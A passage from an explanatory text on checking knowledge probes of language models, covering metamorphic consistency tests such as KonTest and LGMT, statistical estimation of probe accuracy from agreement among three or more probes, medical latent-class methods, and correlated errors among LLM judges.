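If the inputs are related by $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must be related by $\mathcal{R}_o$. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same output for 7.3 and −7.3. If the outputs differ, a tester has found a fault without calculating the square, but a program that returned 5 for every input would pass.

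For a knowledge probe, $\mathcal{R}_i$ could be "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ "the two verdicts are the same". Other relations require the outputs to differ, for instance when $x_2$ is $x_1$ with "not" added.

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using 36 relations and four language tasks. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. Because the datasets included correct answers, the researchers could also check how many errors the method missed:

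| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. For most of the rest, the model made a similar mistake on the altered input.

Some violations were also false alarms. The researchers reviewed 967 violations and judged 62% to be real faults. In one false alarm, a program had misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which changed the text too much. Randomness also affected the results. The researchers reran every failed test nine times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs.

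*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced false alarms by rewriting logic problems according to formal rules, so that "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave answers that violated the expected relation in 21% to 29% of 3,091 pairs. An audit of 360 violations found five false alarms, but people checked only the 54 that another language model had flagged.

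Consistent errors remained common. GPT-5.2 got 26.7% of the original problems wrong, and in about three-fifths of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to the rewritten version. Accuracy can also improve while stability worsens. When the prompt told DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step, its accuracy on the original problems rose from 62% to 72%, but its violation rate also rose, from 21% to 29%.

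### KonTest

*Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) applied metamorphic testing to factual knowledge. Its program, KonTest, takes linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. It started with the ten countries with the highest GDP per person and 200 leading musical acts, then followed links from the countries to ever smaller administrative divisions and from the acts to albums and songs.

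The researchers picked 50 end points at random in each of the two subjects and kept the full path to each, such as Ireland, Ulster, Kinawley. For every pair of names on a path, KonTest generated two yes/no questions with the same meaning. It sent each question in a separate conversation, then both in one conversation, in either order.

KonTest also checks chains of facts. If a model agrees that Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland, it should agree that Kinawley is in Ireland. The results for Falcon, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all released in 2023, were as follows:

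| Comparison | Valid tests | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings in separate conversations | 1,677 | 24.2% |
| Two wordings in the same conversation | 3,403 | 14.0% |
| An answer given alone and one given second in a conversation | 3,402 | 26.5% |
| Chain of facts | 1,497 | 8.9% |
| All tests | 9,979 | 19.2% |

The models probably contradicted themselves less within a conversation because they could see their first answer.

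In the Kinawley example, GPT-3.5 accepted the first two facts and denied the third, but this may not be a contradiction. The village is in Northern Ireland, and Ulster extends across the border, so the model could have interpreted "Ireland" as the island in one question and the republic in another. A chain of facts is a fair test only if every name keeps the same meaning throughout.

Rajan and colleagues also estimated how many facts each model lacked. They counted a fact as missing only if the model failed on it under both wordings, which is close to Yin and colleagues' lenient standard. On average, 16.5% of facts were missing by this measure, compared with 26% under the first wording alone and 33% under the second alone. Counting failures under either wording would have given about 43%.

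Falcon had the smallest gap on places, 3.1%, and was one of the smallest models. The researchers attribute this result to Falcon answering "yes" to everything. KonTest asks only about facts in Wikidata, so a model that always answered "yes" would have no gap and no violations. The researchers left out false claims because Wikidata is incomplete, so a missing link does not prove a claim false. For places, however, it would be easy to include false claims, such as that Kinawley is in Luxembourg.

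Llama 2's contradictions on places went almost entirely in one direction. Of 294 facts, it failed on 1 only under the first wording, on 102 only under the second, and on 37 under both. The second wording seems to have pushed its answers towards "no" without much changing which facts it was most inclined to deny. GPT-3.5's contradictions went both ways, as it failed on 42 facts only under the first wording and on 20 only under the second.

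KonTest tests models' answers, but researchers could apply its comparison between wordings directly to a probe's verdicts. They could not do the same with its chain, in which a third fact follows from two others, because a model may know two facts without having combined them. A probe that accepted the first two facts and rejected the third could be right about what the model knows in all three cases.

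### What two probes show by agreeing

Comparing different probes might seem to provide the missing evidence of validity. Suppose two probes have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$g_{12} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

If two probes answer yes/no questions and make errors independently, they agree on 82% of questions when both are 90% accurate (0.81 + 0.01) and also when both are 10% accurate (0.01 + 0.81). We therefore cannot use agreement between two probes to tell whether both are good or both are bad.

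Disagreement between probes is more informative than agreement, and interpreting it doesn't require their errors to be independent. When two probes disagree about the same fact, exactly one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree. For Mistral, stated confidence and the none-of-the-above probe disagreed on 93% of HellaSwag questions. If both were judging the same thing, at least one of them was wrong on 46.5% or more of the questions.

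*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies this kind of logic to language models that evaluate other models' answers. Its method looks for every combination of accuracies consistent with the judges' decisions, including combinations in which their errors are related. This can expose a bad group of judges, but when the judges agree, many explanations remain possible.

### Recovering accuracies from three probes

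With three probes, the rates of agreement are enough to calculate each probe's accuracy, under strong assumptions. Let $Y$ be +1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it does not, and let $V_i$ be +1 if probe $i$ accepts and −1 if it rejects. The product $V_iY$ is +1 when the probe is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

$$c_i = a_i - (1-a_i) = 2a_i - 1$$

A probe that guesses has $c_i = 0$, and a perfect one has $c_i = 1$. Nobody can observe $Y$, but it drops out when two verdicts are multiplied, because $Y^2 = 1$:

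$$V_iV_j = (V_iY)(V_jY)$$

If the probes err independently and are equally accurate on known and unknown facts, the average of the right-hand side is $c_ic_j$. The average of the left-hand side is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which is observable:

$$m_{ij} = 2g_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$$

Three probes provide three such equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves a single unknown:

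$$\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}} = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3} = c_1^2$$

Suppose the probes agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. Then $m_{12} = 0.48$, $m_{13} = 0.32$ and $m_{23} = 0.24$, which gives $c_1^2 = 0.64$, so $c_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8. The positive root gives $a_1 = 0.9$, and the same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two probes. The negative roots give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which fit the agreements equally well and are ruled out only by the assumption that the probes beat chance.

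The assumption of equal errors on known and unknown facts matters just as much. Suppose three probes each accept 90% of questions at random. Every pair agrees 82% of the time, so the formula gives each probe an accuracy of 90%. If the model knows half the answers, their real accuracy is 50%. This error is likely in practice because many existing probes accept or reject nearly everything.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, remove this assumption by using covariance, which subtracts the agreement expected from the acceptance rates alone:

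$$\text{Cov}(V_i, V_j) = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)$$

Here $b$ is the share of known questions minus the share of unknown ones, and $\pi_i$ is the average of probe $i$'s accuracy on known questions and its accuracy on unknown ones. The covariances between the three random probes are zero, so the probes no longer look accurate. Jaffe and colleagues estimate $b$ from how the verdicts of three classifiers vary together. Their method still requires the classifiers' errors to be independent among known questions and among unknown ones.

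Zhao and colleagues' results for Mistral on MMLU roughly test the simpler formula. Token probability and stated confidence agreed on 59% of questions, stated confidence and self-reflection on 54%, and token probability and self-reflection on 53%. The values in the last column below are approximate and derived from the published rejection rates and F1 scores.

| Probe | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Accuracy judged by correctness labels |
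|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 68% | 61% |
| Stated confidence | 74% | 65% |
| Self-reflection | 58% | 51% |

The formula ranks the probes correctly but gives each a higher accuracy than the labels do. Lucky guesses in the labels, related errors, or chance alone could explain this. With 1,000 questions, each rate of agreement has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The estimate for token probability would have been 76% if the 53% had been 56%, and 50% if it had been 50%. The method needs either far more questions or much better probes.

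### From patient records to language models

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often have several imperfect tests and no certain diagnosis. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated how often different observers made errors in patient records when the true response was unknown. The procedure starts with guesses about each observer's accuracy. It calculates from these how likely each possible true response is, uses those probabilities to update the accuracy estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

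In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates without knowing who has the disease, if researchers apply both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* describes a later use of their model on malaria tests. For knowledge probes, the two populations could be questions about famous facts and questions about obscure ones. But a probe may well have different error rates on the two sets, which would violate that assumption.

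Researchers have since used these methods to combine people's labels for training data, and more recently the decisions of language models acting as judges. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the three-way equations above to combine noisy sources of labels. *SkillAggregation* (2024) includes Dawid and Skene's procedure among methods for combining judges' decisions without reference answers. Both problems differ from probing because different people or models can be wrong for different reasons, while knowledge probes usually all draw on the same model.

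### When probes share their errors

If a model confidently believes something false, several probes will probably all accept it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect* by separating two kinds of wrong answer. The model repeats a self-consistent error in all 15 sampled answers, while an inconsistent error varies between samples. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

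| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.92 | 0.79 |

All four methods did worse on the same type of question, which we would not expect if their errors were independent. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

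Shared errors distort the estimates. Suppose three probes are each 70% accurate, but the first two rely on a common signal and agree 82% of the time. The third errs independently, so it agrees with each of the others 58% of the time. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 90% for the first two and only 60% for the third. A researcher relying on these estimates would discard the only probe that adds independent evidence. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows mathematically that a hidden link between two sources raises the estimated accuracy of both and lowers that of the remaining one.

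Adding more probes helps less than the numbers suggest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten language-model judges that chose the better of two responses. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

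A second model can help because it may make different errors. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were ones that Llama 3.1 70B also made consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on another model's hidden states and combined its score with the first classifier's, which improved detection of self-consistent errors. But because the second model adds its own knowledge, better detection of wrong answers doesn't show whether the first model knew the right ones.

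With only three probes, the agreements usually fit the equations whether or not the errors are independent. A fourth allows a partial check. Under the same assumptions as before,

$$m_{12}\,m_{34} = m_{13}\,m_{24} = m_{14}\,m_{23}$$

because each product equals $c_1c_2c_3c_4$. If just two of the probes share an additional signal, these products will generally differ. If all four respond only to how famous the subject of a question is, the products will match. The formula will then give each probe's accuracy at detecting fame.

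Statistical models can allow for related errors, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does for judges, but someone still has to choose the form of the dependence between errors. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a fully reliable reference. They report that models with different assumptions about dependence can all fit the data well but give different estimates of the same tests' accuracy. A good fit is therefore not enough to validate the estimates.

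### Is there a single fact to agree on?

All these calculations assume that the probes measure the same hidden fact about each question, which is whether the model knows the answer. Existing probes may instead measure different things, such as whether a particular answer is right or whether the model can recognize an answer it rarely gives. Two probes could then disagree without either being wrong, and the minimum error rates calculated from their disagreement would be meaningless.

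Medicine has the same problem. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* points out that sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, has no true reference test, and compares it to psychological concepts such as intelligence, which researchers can measure only indirectly. *Latent Class Analysis of Noninvasive Methods and Liver Biopsy* used the agreement among biopsy and three non-invasive tests to estimate each test's accuracy. It estimated that biopsy, a traditional reference test, had a sensitivity of only 0.30 for cirrhosis. Biopsy may miss most cases, or the non-invasive tests may agree with one another about something slightly different from what a biopsy shows. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the agreement alone.

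Despite this objection, the method may still work for probes with a common target. Researchers could first define the target, for example that the model gives the right answer under every wording in a declared set, and then compare only probes designed to detect it. They would need at least three probes for each target, preferably using different kinds of evidence. Grouping probes by high agreement would be unreliable, since the none-of-the-above probe and the request for more information agree mainly because both accept most questions.

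Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the accuracy of judges and the errors they share. For knowledge probes, the nearest equivalent to these examples is planted and removed facts. Researchers could measure how often two probes make the same mistake on these facts and use that rate to correct the estimates for ordinary questions, provided the probes share errors about as often on ordinary questions as on the planted and removed facts.
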